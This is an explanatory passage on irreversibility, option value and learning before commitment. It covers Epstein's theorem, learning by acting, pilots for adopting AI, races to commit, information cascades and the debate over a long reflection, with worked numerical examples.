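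Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the irreversibility of spending often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of damage, though not in every model of warming. The paper examines cases where society can still avoid a tipping point beyond which the damage is irreversible, using the possible invasion of Lake Michigan by Asian carp as an example. It suggests that some policy disputes persist because people mean different things by precaution and disagree about how irreversible the damage would be. In the earlier lake example, two people who agreed on every other number would disagree about the plant if one put τ at 10 percent and the other at 40.

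### When learning calls for caution

One way to predict how learning affects a first decision is to compare how much the news will be worth after each possible choice. De Lara (2018) explains in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* that people who expect to learn have the same aim as people who don't, but also want the news to be useful. If the news is worth less after a larger commitment, people who expect to learn should commit less at first than people who don't. In the flooding example, the news is worth 4 to a town that has waited and nothing to a town that has permanently flooded its valley.

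In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein proved a theorem that turns this idea into a test. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state it as follows. Let x₁ be the first decision, x₂ the second, and C(x₁) the set of second decisions that the first leaves open. Let πᵢ be the probability of state zᵢ once the news has arrived, and B₂ the benefit in the second period. The best that people can expect at that point is

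J(x₁, π) = max Σ πᵢB₂(x₁, x₂, zᵢ), with x₂ chosen from C(x₁).

J₁, the slope of J with respect to x₁, measures how much a slightly larger first commitment adds to later benefits. People who expect better information should commit no more than they otherwise would if J₁ is a concave function of the probabilities, and no less if it is convex. The theorem assumes that J itself is concave and smooth in x₁.

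Better information makes people's later beliefs more varied without changing the average belief. Variation lowers the average of a concave function, so it makes an early commitment less attractive. Suppose the town can flood any share of the valley now and more later, but can't drain what it has flooded. If the probability of a good outcome is π, the flooded valley is expected to bring 20π − 10 in the second period. When this is positive, the town will flood the rest of the valley anyway, so an early start adds nothing to later benefits. When it is negative, the town is stuck with whatever it has flooded. Hence

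J₁ = min(0, 20π − 10),

which is concave. Without news, π stays at 0.6 and J₁ is zero, so the first period's benefit of 2 is enough to justify flooding. With full news, π becomes 1 or 0 and J₁ is −4 on average, so a benefit of 2 is too small.

J₁ is often neither concave nor convex, and the theorem is then inconclusive. Ulph and Ulph showed that this happens even in the simplest model of global warming.

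Gollier and colleagues found an answer to one such problem by looking at how people value consumption. In their model, people enjoy a product that may be toxic, and the damage depends on how much they consume in both periods. Research will reveal something about the danger before the second period. People may want to consume freely until then, since they can cut back more efficiently when they know more. But they will face a larger risk later because they will respond to the research, for example by consuming a lot after a reassuring result. They may want to prepare for that risk by consuming less now.

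Let v be the utility of consumption in the second period, with primes for its derivatives. *Absolute risk aversion* is A = −v″/v′. *Absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people save in response to a future risk. Gollier and colleagues find that learning calls for less early consumption when

P > 2A.

They prove this for small risks and for risks with two possible outcomes. In a common family of utility functions, v′ is c⁻ᵞ, where c is consumption. A is then γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition requires γ to be below 1. This means that doubling people's consumption must reduce the value of an extra unit by less than half.

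Suppose each unit of accumulated consumption will bring a net gain of 1 with probability 0.75 and a net loss of 1 otherwise, and a study is equally likely to move the probability of a gain to 0.9 or 0.6. If γ is one half, the prospect of the study raises the expected future loss of utility from consuming a unit now by about 3 percent. If γ is 2, it lowers that loss by about 4 percent, so people should consume more of the suspect product while they wait for the results. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions quite restrictive but plausible.

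### How widely the effect holds

Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as both necessary and sufficient, but Narain and colleagues object that they are only sufficient. Both claims can be correct if the conditions are necessary for a rule that covers every possible improvement in information. When the conditions fail, learning may still justify caution in a particular case.

Narain and colleagues think the effect holds more widely than earlier work had suggested, partly because people had misjudged which choice was flexible. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm must buy its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they can't. Epstein took this as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues answer that the firm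 is choosing the more flexible option in both cases, because a small factory allows a wider range of outputs when workers can replace machines, and a large one does when they can't. Keeping options open can therefore require a large early investment, for instance in schools or archives that later generations will need in order to reconsider their values.

The effect does fail in another of Epstein's examples. A person divides wealth between spending now and saving, learns what return the savings will earn from then on, and then divides the savings again. Saving more at first keeps more options open. But someone who strongly prefers steady consumption will save less when they expect to learn the return. The information will help them use their savings better, so they can afford to spend more now.

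Suppose the person has 100 units, the first period's savings earn nothing, and the second period's savings are equally likely to keep their value or quadruple. The willingness to shift consumption between periods is called the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*. The best first-period saving under the utility functions in Epstein's example is as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Saving without learning | Saving with learning |
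|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| 2 | 76.5 | 76.9 |

The effect reverses when the elasticity falls below 1, though the change is small in both cases. In these utility functions a low elasticity also implies high risk aversion, so either might cause the reversal. Narain and colleagues therefore ran simulations with preferences that separate the two. Learning reduced saving only when the elasticity was low, whether risk aversion was high or low.

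*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) concludes that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. Someone who can't bear a lean year may reasonably give up some flexibility to avoid one. Poor people are often in this position, and following advice to wait for better information is harder for them than for people with savings.

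### Learning only by acting

The flooding example has assumed so far that the town will learn the truth whether or not it floods the valley. Saphores and Carr use Fisher and Hanemann's term *dependent learning* for cases in which people learn only if they act, at least in part. Suppose nobody can tell whether the reservoir is a mistake until the town has lived beside it. Flooding still pays 2 now, followed by 10 with probability 0.6 or −10 with probability 0.4. A town that waits will have to decide in the second period without news, so waiting is worth only 2. A town that acts can reverse a mistake at a cost of c, so for any c up to 10, acting is worth

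2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4c = 8 − 0.4c.

Acting is always worth at least 4, so the town should act whatever the reversal cost, c. When the town could learn by waiting, waiting was worth 6, and acting was better only if c was below 5.

If the reversal cost is 10 or more, the news comes too late for the town to use. Acting is then better only because it brings 2 units in the first period, and without them the two choices would be equally good. Dependent learning therefore removes the reason to wait for news, but it adds no reason to act if people can no longer use what they learn.

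If a mistake is easy to undo, people may have reason to try something they expect to fail. Suppose the chance of a loss is 0.7 instead of 0.4. Permanently flooding the valley would then lose 2 on average, and a town that could learn nothing by waiting would not flood it. But if restoring the valley costs only 2, flooding is worth 2 + 3 − 1.4 = 3.6. Flooding remains worthwhile until restoration costs about 7.

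People can often learn something by either route. Let q be the chance of learning the truth while waiting and a the chance of learning it by acting. As long as the commitment looks acceptable on average, acting is better when

b + ap[L − min(c, L)] > qpL,

where b is again the first period's benefit, p the chance of a mistake and L the loss. With the original numbers, a reversal cost of 6 and certain learning from action, the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 4q. The town should then wait only if waiting has more than a 90 percent chance of revealing the truth.

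Some goods, such as friendship, a religious vocation or a quiet valley, may be hard to judge without living with them. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued for "experiments of living", in which people try different ways of life as long as they do not injure others. People who have not made a commitment can then learn from how it turns out for someone who has.

Suppose ten towns face the same irreversible choice, and learning the truth about one reservoir would settle it for all of them. If one town floods its valley and the others wait, the first can expect 4 and each of the others 6, for a total of 58. If all ten act at once, the total is 40, and if all ten wait, nobody learns anything and the total is 20. So it is best overall for one town to go first, but each would rather be one of the other nine. Without some reward for the first town, all ten may wait for another to begin.

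Experiments in living have a similar problem, since the people who try a new way of life are the ones harmed if it goes badly. Children raised in a commune face this risk without having chosen to join. People's later approval of an experiment is weak evidence that it was good, as it is for the decision to become a parent.

We may learn how harmful global warming is from the harm itself. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, study how a tax on emissions should rise when the severity of the damage is still unknown. They find that the tax should grow faster than the economy while there has been too little warming to reveal the long-run damage, and more slowly once warming provides that information. Waiting at a safe level of emissions may therefore leave the severity of the damage unknown, though this does not imply that anyone should warm the planet to find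 out.

### Small and reversible trials

People who can learn only by acting may still be able to start small. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2026) consider an investor who can add money to a project but never withdraw it. The project is either good or bad, and the investor sees noisy evidence of which. The evidence gets clearer as the investment grows, as when a shareholder in a start-up gains access to board meetings. An investor who puts in more therefore learns more, but loses more if the project is bad.

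Ekström and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how quickly the evidence gets clearer, the investor should proceed gradually, adding slightly more each time confidence reaches a required level. That level rises with the amount already invested, so evidence too weak to justify a large stake can justify a small one. If confidence falls, the investor should stop adding and wait for it to recover.

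A trial that people can abandon is safer still. Suppose the town can flood a small side valley for a season at a cost of t, and this trial reveals the truth about the reservoir with probability q. The town can then decide about the main valley in the second period. The trial is worth 2 + 4q − t, compared with 4 for irreversibly flooding the main valley at once. The town should therefore pay up to 2 units for a perfectly reliable trial, up to 1 for a trial that works three quarters of the time, and nothing for a trial that works half the time.

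A trial also has little use if the full commitment is easy to undo. Even a free and perfectly reliable trial is worth only 6, and flooding the main valley is worth more than that if restoring it costs less than 5. Similarly, a buyer who can return a product cheaply doesn't need a separate trial, because they can buy the product and test it.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a different benefit of starting small. A firm can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait until the next period to see how good AI has become. Installing it costs a fixed amount, I, that the firm can't recover. The firm's yearly gain is Akm, where A is the importance of the task, k the firm's skill at using AI, and m how good the available AI is. If M is how good AI will be in the next period and D is the discount factor, waiting is worth

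D × E[max(AkM − I, 0)].

A pilot costs p and raises the firm's skill by ℓ, so it is worth

D × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)] − p.

If a firm installs the system now, it gains immediately and improves its skill, but its system will benefit from only a fraction ρ of later progress in AI. Tewari calls this fraction modularity. The following values come from an example in which installation costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12 and today's AI has a quality of 1.

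| Expected quality of AI in the next period | Modularity, ρ | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

If the installed system can absorb little later progress, the firm should run a pilot in both cases shown, but if it can absorb most of that progress, the firm should install it at once. Greater uncertainty about AI's progress makes both waiting and the pilot more valuable, because the firm can still decline to install, but it does not affect the value of installing now. The pilot is better than waiting only if the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. At an expected quality of 1.8, the firm should pay up to about 0.22 for the pilot.

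Tewari assumes only two periods, a firm that is indifferent to risk, no competitors and no extra cost for modularity. The firm also knows in advance how much skill the pilot will bring. The pilot therefore doesn't reveal whether the project is a good idea, which is usually what people want to learn from a trial of their values. Tewari acknowledges that pilots can reveal this, and that including it in the model would give them a second source of value. The numbers are illustrative rather than estimates, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI.

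Commitments about values can have something like modularity. A constitution that courts can reinterpret may incorporate some of what people learn after adopting it, which makes early adoption less dangerous. An expiry date can serve a similar purpose. The simulation in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can leave society more flexible. Tewari adds that a firm should decide beforehand which results would lead it to expand a pilot and which would lead it to stop, since otherwise the pilot may continue indefinitely without settling anything.

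The results of trying out a value are hardest to interpret when being able to leave changes the experience. Volunteers who spend a year in a monastery may find out whether they like the routine, but they won't learn how they would live with a vow they could never take back.

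## When waiting is unsafe

Trials and further thought are useful only if people can still choose afterwards. While a town waits, a neighbouring town may dam the river upstream, or the national government may sell the valley. This interim risk adds to the losses that delay causes anyway, such as the deaths of people whom an earlier decision would have saved.

### Losing the choice

In the flooding example, committing now is worth 4, while waiting and learning is worth 6. Let s now be the chance that the town loses the choice while it waits, and suppose that it then gets nothing. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − s), which is less than 4 if s is above one third, and in that case the town should commit at once.

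Losing the choice may be worse than getting nothing. If it means that a rival imposes something worth −4 to the town, waiting is worth 6(1 − s) − 4s, and the town should commit if s is above one fifth. In general, let V be the value of committing now, W the value of an informed choice later, and R the value of what happens if the town loses the choice. The town should commit when

s > (W − V)/(W − R).

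If the rival's choice were worth −34, a 5 percent chance of it would be enough to justify flooding now. But hurrying makes sense only if the town's own commitment is fairly good. If flooding now were worth 2 instead of 4, the town should wait unless the chance of a rival imposing −4 exceeded 40 percent.

The risk of losing the choice also accumulates while the town waits. At 2 percent a year, the town should wait up to about 20 years for the news if losing the choice is worth 0, and up to about 11 years if the rival would impose an outcome worth −4.

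### Races to commit

The rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose two factions share a country without a constitution, and either could impose a permanent one today. If only one faction does so, the result is worth 4 to that faction and −4 to the other. If both keep inquiring, they will eventually agree on a constitution worth 6 to each. If both try to impose their own at once, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value for each is 0.

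Let s be the chance that the other faction strikes. Waiting is worth 6(1 − s) − 4s and striking is worth 4(1 − s), so a faction should strike if s is above one third. This threshold is higher than one fifth because a faction that strikes may now collide with the other. If each faction were sure that the other would wait, both would wait.

But suppose each faction thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is reckless and will strike regardless. That risk alone does not justify striking, but each faction also knows that a cautious opponent has the same worry and might strike out of fear. If it puts the chance of that at 20 percent, the total chance of a strike is 36 percent, which is high enough that it should strike first. Both factions may therefore strike and expect 0, even though neither is reckless and both would have preferred to wait for 6.

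More rivals make this harder to avoid. If ten rivals each have an independent 4 percent chance of striking, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will. A larger prize also makes it harder, as the table shows.

| | If imposing a constitution is worth 4 | If imposing a constitution is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 6 each | 6 each |
| One strikes | 4 and −4 | 8 and −4 |
| Both strike | 0 each on average | 2 each on average |

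When the prize is 8, each faction does better by striking, even if it is certain that the other will wait. Both therefore strike and expect 2, when they could have had 6 if both had waited.

Economists have studied similar races between firms. *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly* (Pawlina and Kort, 2004) extends McDonald and Siegel's one-firm investment problem to two competitors. Each can make one irreversible investment that raises its own profit and takes business from the other. If one plans to invest at its ideal time, the other would rather invest just before that than come second, so the first plans to move earlier still. This continues until the firm with the higher costs no longer minds coming second, and its competitor invests then.

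Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent, volatility is 20 percent and demand has no trend, as in the standard case for one firm. The two firms have almost the same costs, and each earns 1 unit of profit per unit of demand. If only one invests, it earns 3 and the other earns 0.4. Once both have invested, each earns 1.2. A firm that could not be overtaken would invest when the extra profit from going first, if it lasted forever, was worth twice the cost. In Pawlina and Kort's equations, the race makes one firm invest when that profit is worth only 91 percent of the cost. The investment loses money compared with neither firm investing, but coming second would be worse. At that moment, each firm is worth less than half what it would be worth if both waited.

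If the sole investor earned less than 2.4 instead of 3, neither firm would gain by moving first, and they could wait together. Pawlina and Kort find that greater uncertainty also favours waiting together. A clear difference between the firms can either reduce or increase the pressure to invest first. In the race just described, raising the weaker firm's cost by 20 percent raises that firm's own value by about 23 percent, because the stronger firm has less reason to hurry. But if the firms had been waiting together, a rise in the weaker firm's cost could start a race that left both worse off.

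Customers may benefit when firms race to improve a product, but people who have to live under a hastily written constitution are less likely to benefit, because the winner may gain power over them by moving early.

### What an agreement would have to achieve

When the prize is 4, the factions need only reassurance. Suppose they allow inspections, and inspectors discover a planned strike with probability d, early enough for the other faction to strike too. A surprise is then less likely to succeed, so each faction has less to gain from attempting one and less to fear from waiting. Each should keep waiting unless it thinks the chance of a strike is above

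(1 + 2d)/3.

This is one third without inspections, and two thirds if inspectors discover half of all planned strikes in time.

When the prize is 8, reassurance is not enough, because each faction would cheat even if it trusted the other completely. To prevent this, inspectors have to discover more than a third of planned strikes, or more than 47 percent if each faction thinks the other has a 20 percent chance of cheating. The factions could instead agree on a penalty worth more than 2 units, or promise to share power so that winning is worth less than 6.

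Inspectors also need visible evidence and enough time to act on it. They can watch a town build a dam over several years, but a faction can prepare to seize a parliament in secret. An inspection that discovers the plan only after the seizure does not increase d.

### Waiting for others to find out

Even without rivals, a group may wait too long, as the ten towns might if each hoped another would flood its valley first. Suppose they all want the results of the same study, which any of them could fund for 1 unit, and each town loses 0.1 units for every year without the results. If there is about a 10 percent chance that one of the other nine will pay within the year, a town does equally well by paying now or waiting another year. If all ten towns behave in a way that maintains this balance, nine years pass on average before one of them pays.

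Together, the towns lose 9 units through delay because each is trying to avoid paying 1. On average, each is no better off than if it had paid for the whole study alone on the first day. They could avoid nearly all of this loss by contributing 0.1 units each at the start.

People can also inquire by watching one another, which is easy but may teach them little. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain why with a simple model. People decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private signal about whether it is good, and can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob goes next, and follows his if it agrees with Ann's choice and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol should adopt too, even if her signal is unfavourable, because their choices outweigh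 it. Nobody can then infer her signal from her choice, so the next person is in the same position as she was, and everyone afterwards adopts. If Ann and Bob both reject, everyone after them rejects too. If they disagree, the process starts again with Carol.

If each signal is right 70 percent of the time, such an *information cascade* begins after about two and a half people on average, and it leads to the wrong choice 25 percent of the time, however many people follow. If people shared their signals and waited for a lead of four, as in the earlier example, they could reduce the error to 3.3 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the transplant queue had refused them. They add that people are more likely to copy others when private information is costly to get.

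Cascades are fragile because they rest on a few early choices, so a little new public information can end one. But people who inherit their ancestors' values without the reasons for them may be in a cascade without knowing it, and even if a billion of them agree, they may have little more evidence than the first three people did.

### Inquiry in interested hands

Sometimes the evidence comes from someone who wants the decision-maker to wait. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) apply their model to a regulator who can recall a drug and a manufacturer who wants the recall delayed. The manufacturer must report results truthfully but can choose which tests to run and when.

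Suppose the regulator will recall the drug if she thinks it more than 50 percent likely to be dangerous, and she now puts the chance at 60 percent. The manufacturer designs a test that every safe drug passes, along with two thirds of dangerous ones. This drug therefore has an 80 percent chance of passing. If it passes, the regulator lowers her estimate to exactly 50 percent and waits. The test reduces the chance of a recall from 100 percent to 20 percent, although it is honest and the regulator interprets it correctly. She gains nothing from the test on average, because after a pass she would do just as well by recalling the drug.

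Orlov and colleagues show that a strongly biased adviser will keep quiet while the regulator is content to wait, and release a little information whenever she is about to act. The adviser would do better with a binding promise to disclose the full results at a later date. If the promise isn't binding, the regulator will believe it only if the adviser's interests are close enough to hers, and in that case she benefits too.

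An adviser who wants a decision-maker to act early has less success than one who wants her to wait. She expects him to reveal evidence soon to hurry her, so she waits for it, and in the model's equilibrium he reveals everything at once. Control over the evidence is therefore more useful for prolonging an inquiry than for cutting it short. An industry that profits from a morally doubtful practice could delay a ban by paying for another inconclusive study each time legislators were ready to pass one.

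Someone may also take control of the inquiry and decide what it concludes. Suppose honest inquiry starts with a 50 percent chance of error and halves it every ten years, but each year there is a 0.5 percent chance that somebody permanently captures the inquiry and dictates a wrong answer. The total chance of error falls to about 19 percent after 29 years, then rises to 39 percent after a century. After about 140 years, the inquiry is no more reliable than at the start. In this case, people should stop after 29 years even if waiting has no other drawback, unless they can make capture less likely.

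### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for waiting is the *long reflection*. EA Forum's *Long reflection* defines it as a hypothetical period in which humanity works out how best to realise its long-term potential. Ord describes three phases in *The Precipice*. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. It then reflects on what it wants, and only afterwards takes steps that might lock in the course of its future, such as settling other star systems or redesigning human biology.

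In his book, Ord allows centuries or more for the reflection. In a research agenda, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years. In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and elsewhere mentions a million years. If humanity lasts for a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as about seven hours of an 80-year life.

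MacAskill's reason is that even thoughtful people have been confident in terrible moral views. Aristotle cared deeply about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects later generations to find equally serious mistakes in our views. During the reflection, he would commit people only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as knowing more, empathising better and cooperating. AI systems could supply arguments, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. If some disagreements remained, people could compromise by devoting different parts of the universe to different values.

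Ord wrote in 2026, in replies to Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that he would ideally like thousands of years of reflection before anyone builds superintelligence. He would delay only radical technologies and choices, and would be cautious about giving the process a formal structure, because that might make it more likely to get stuck. He says philosophy, politics and religion have brought great moral progress over the last three thousand years without such a structure, and he wants that process to continue.

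Dai doubts that time to think is the main thing people lack. He thinks they are also bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, easy to manipulate and strongly driven by status. He proposes a long *self-correction* to repair these flaws, though it might fail. Ord replied that he sees this as part of the same project, but he would secure humanity first. Dai thinks humanity cannot be secure until most of the correction is complete, since flawed people may derail the process or end it early out of overconfidence.

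Interim risk explains why Ord puts security first. He has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If every century were as dangerous, humanity would have about a one in 80 million chance of surviving 10,000 years. With the payoffs in the flooding example, waiting 10,000 years is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about one in 25,000.

### Whether safety can come first

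To make humanity that safe, people may have to make some of the decisions that the reflection is supposed to examine. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) gives nuclear war as an example. Eliminating the danger might require a world government, or one dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either could be very hard to undo. MacAskill suggests that people might enhance their intelligence before reflecting, but whether to alter human nature is one of the questions he wants them to reflect on.

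Ord anticipates part of this objection in *The Precipice*. He thinks a world government could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or fixing bad values, and guesses that humanity needs only the binding international rules required to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone. A treaty setting such rules can expire, so it has a much higher reversal rate than a world state. But his reply depends on that guess, and the earlier example of the two factions suggests that the rules would have to be stricter where a country could gain more by breaking them.

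The objection does refute the idea of two cleanly separate stages. People will have to make some lasting decisions before they have reflected much, and can at best choose the options that are easiest to revise.

### Whether restraint becomes lock-in

Stocker also expects somebody to break the reflection. A group that valued being first to the stars more than the results of the debate would leave before it ended. If others expected this, they would have less reason to hold back, as in the race between the factions. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could make everyone wait.

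He considers escaping the race by finishing quickly. By the estimates he cites, a planet-sized computer could repeat all the thinking humans have ever done in about a millionth of a second. But people would first have to build the computer and decide what to ask it, and they could make irreversible mistakes while doing so.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader attack in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He points out that lasting change rarely comes from a single decision. Many small choices by different people add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, enough to deserve the name "world government". People would get used to a static world and might come to admire it. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever,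 which would make the delay itself a form of value lock-in.

In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord calls this a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill wants to ban all new technology until the reflection is over. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (Schubert, 2021), a forum discussion, one commenter suggests allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that nobody could reverse in principle. Hanson answers that reversal is always a matter of cost and coordination, and that if we allow enough of both, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. Another commenter argues that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future that contains little of what people value. Hanson disagrees, in part because he would prefer the competitive society of emulated human brains described in his book to an endless reflection.

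Ord's reply answers the charge that the reflection would freeze society, but it does not solve the problem of enforcement. Restraint is hardest with radical technologies because they are the most likely to give whoever has them first a lasting advantage. A narrow ban would need less policing than a general one, but it would still have to hold for a very long time against people with strong reasons to break it.

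The rule for ending the reflection is also hard to design. Suppose the world consists of 50 independent blocs. If all of them must agree to stop and each is 90 percent likely to agree, a vote to stop succeeds about once in 200 attempts. But if any single bloc can end the reflection and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, there is a 40 percent chance that it ends within the first year. A rule between these, such as a two-thirds majority, is clearly better, though the blocs would have to agree on it before they had learned much from the reflection.

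### Whether stagnation helps people think

People might reason badly even if their reflection were peaceful and voluntary. Farmers, engineers and traders find out when they are wrong because crops fail, bridges fall and customers leave. Some critics fear that a society that limited growth and competition would lose such checks. Ideas might then spread because they were flattering, or because people punished those who doubted them. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they might use moral arguments mainly to gain an advantage over one another.

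Stocker adds that the pressures people wrote under gave great works of philosophy some of their strengths as well as their weaknesses. Aristotle may have defended slavery because his society depended on it. The philosophers of a long reflection would likewise depend on whatever institutions kept the reflection going, and might be just as blind to those institutions' faults.

If Ord's version delays only a few radical choices, most growth and invention can continue, so this criticism applies mainly to stricter versions. MacAskill also wants different societies to try different ways of life, and suggests in *What We Owe the Future* that fairly free migration would show which of them people prefer, which would provide some of the missing feedback. However, he also wants to prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the others, possibly by limiting how populous a country can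 become. Such a limit would keep migrants out of the countries they liked best. Migration can also be a misleading guide, since a society may be pleasant because it lives at its neighbours' expense.

One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* recommends moving forward a little, seeing what happens and then deliberating again. This suits cases where people can learn only by acting. But some of the most important choices may be impossible to try on a small scale. Even if people launched a single settlement in another star system as an experiment, it might be able to expand by itself, beyond their control.

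### Who will hold the options

Even if humanity keeps its options open and nobody breaks the truce, the benefit depends on what later people do with those options. Some writers argue that we should prevent extinction even if we doubt that the future will be good, because our descendants can decide later to stop. Winston (2023), in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, replies that people who could calmly agree to end a terrible society would probably not have created one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, likewise expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could now. They conclude that this source of option value is small, though they favour reducing the risk of extinction for other reasons.

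In the flooding example, the quasi-option value of 4 depends on the town leaving the valley alone if it turns out to be precious. If u is the chance that the council in charge in that case will act on the news, the quasi-option value is 4u. Half of all possible future councils might be wise enough to do so, but u could still be only 10 percent if unwise councils are the ones that let things go wrong. The option would then be worth 0.4, and the town should flood the valley now rather than rely on a future council.

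The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom Winston quotes, makes a similar point about people unsure whether preventing suffering should come first. If they leave the question to wise descendants, those descendants will act on the answer in the futures that need it least. Gloor still gives option value some weight, because later people will know more and may still have some harm to prevent. Winston wants some resources to go towards preventing the worst futures now, but does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction, and neither argument is a reason to stop inquiring.

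People can also try to raise u by dividing power among their successors. If any one of four independent groups could stop the flooding, and each had a 10 percent chance of being wise enough to do so in the bad case, u would be 34 percent and the quasi-option value would rise from 0.4 to about 1.4. But a group with this veto could also block a reservoir that the town had good reason to build.
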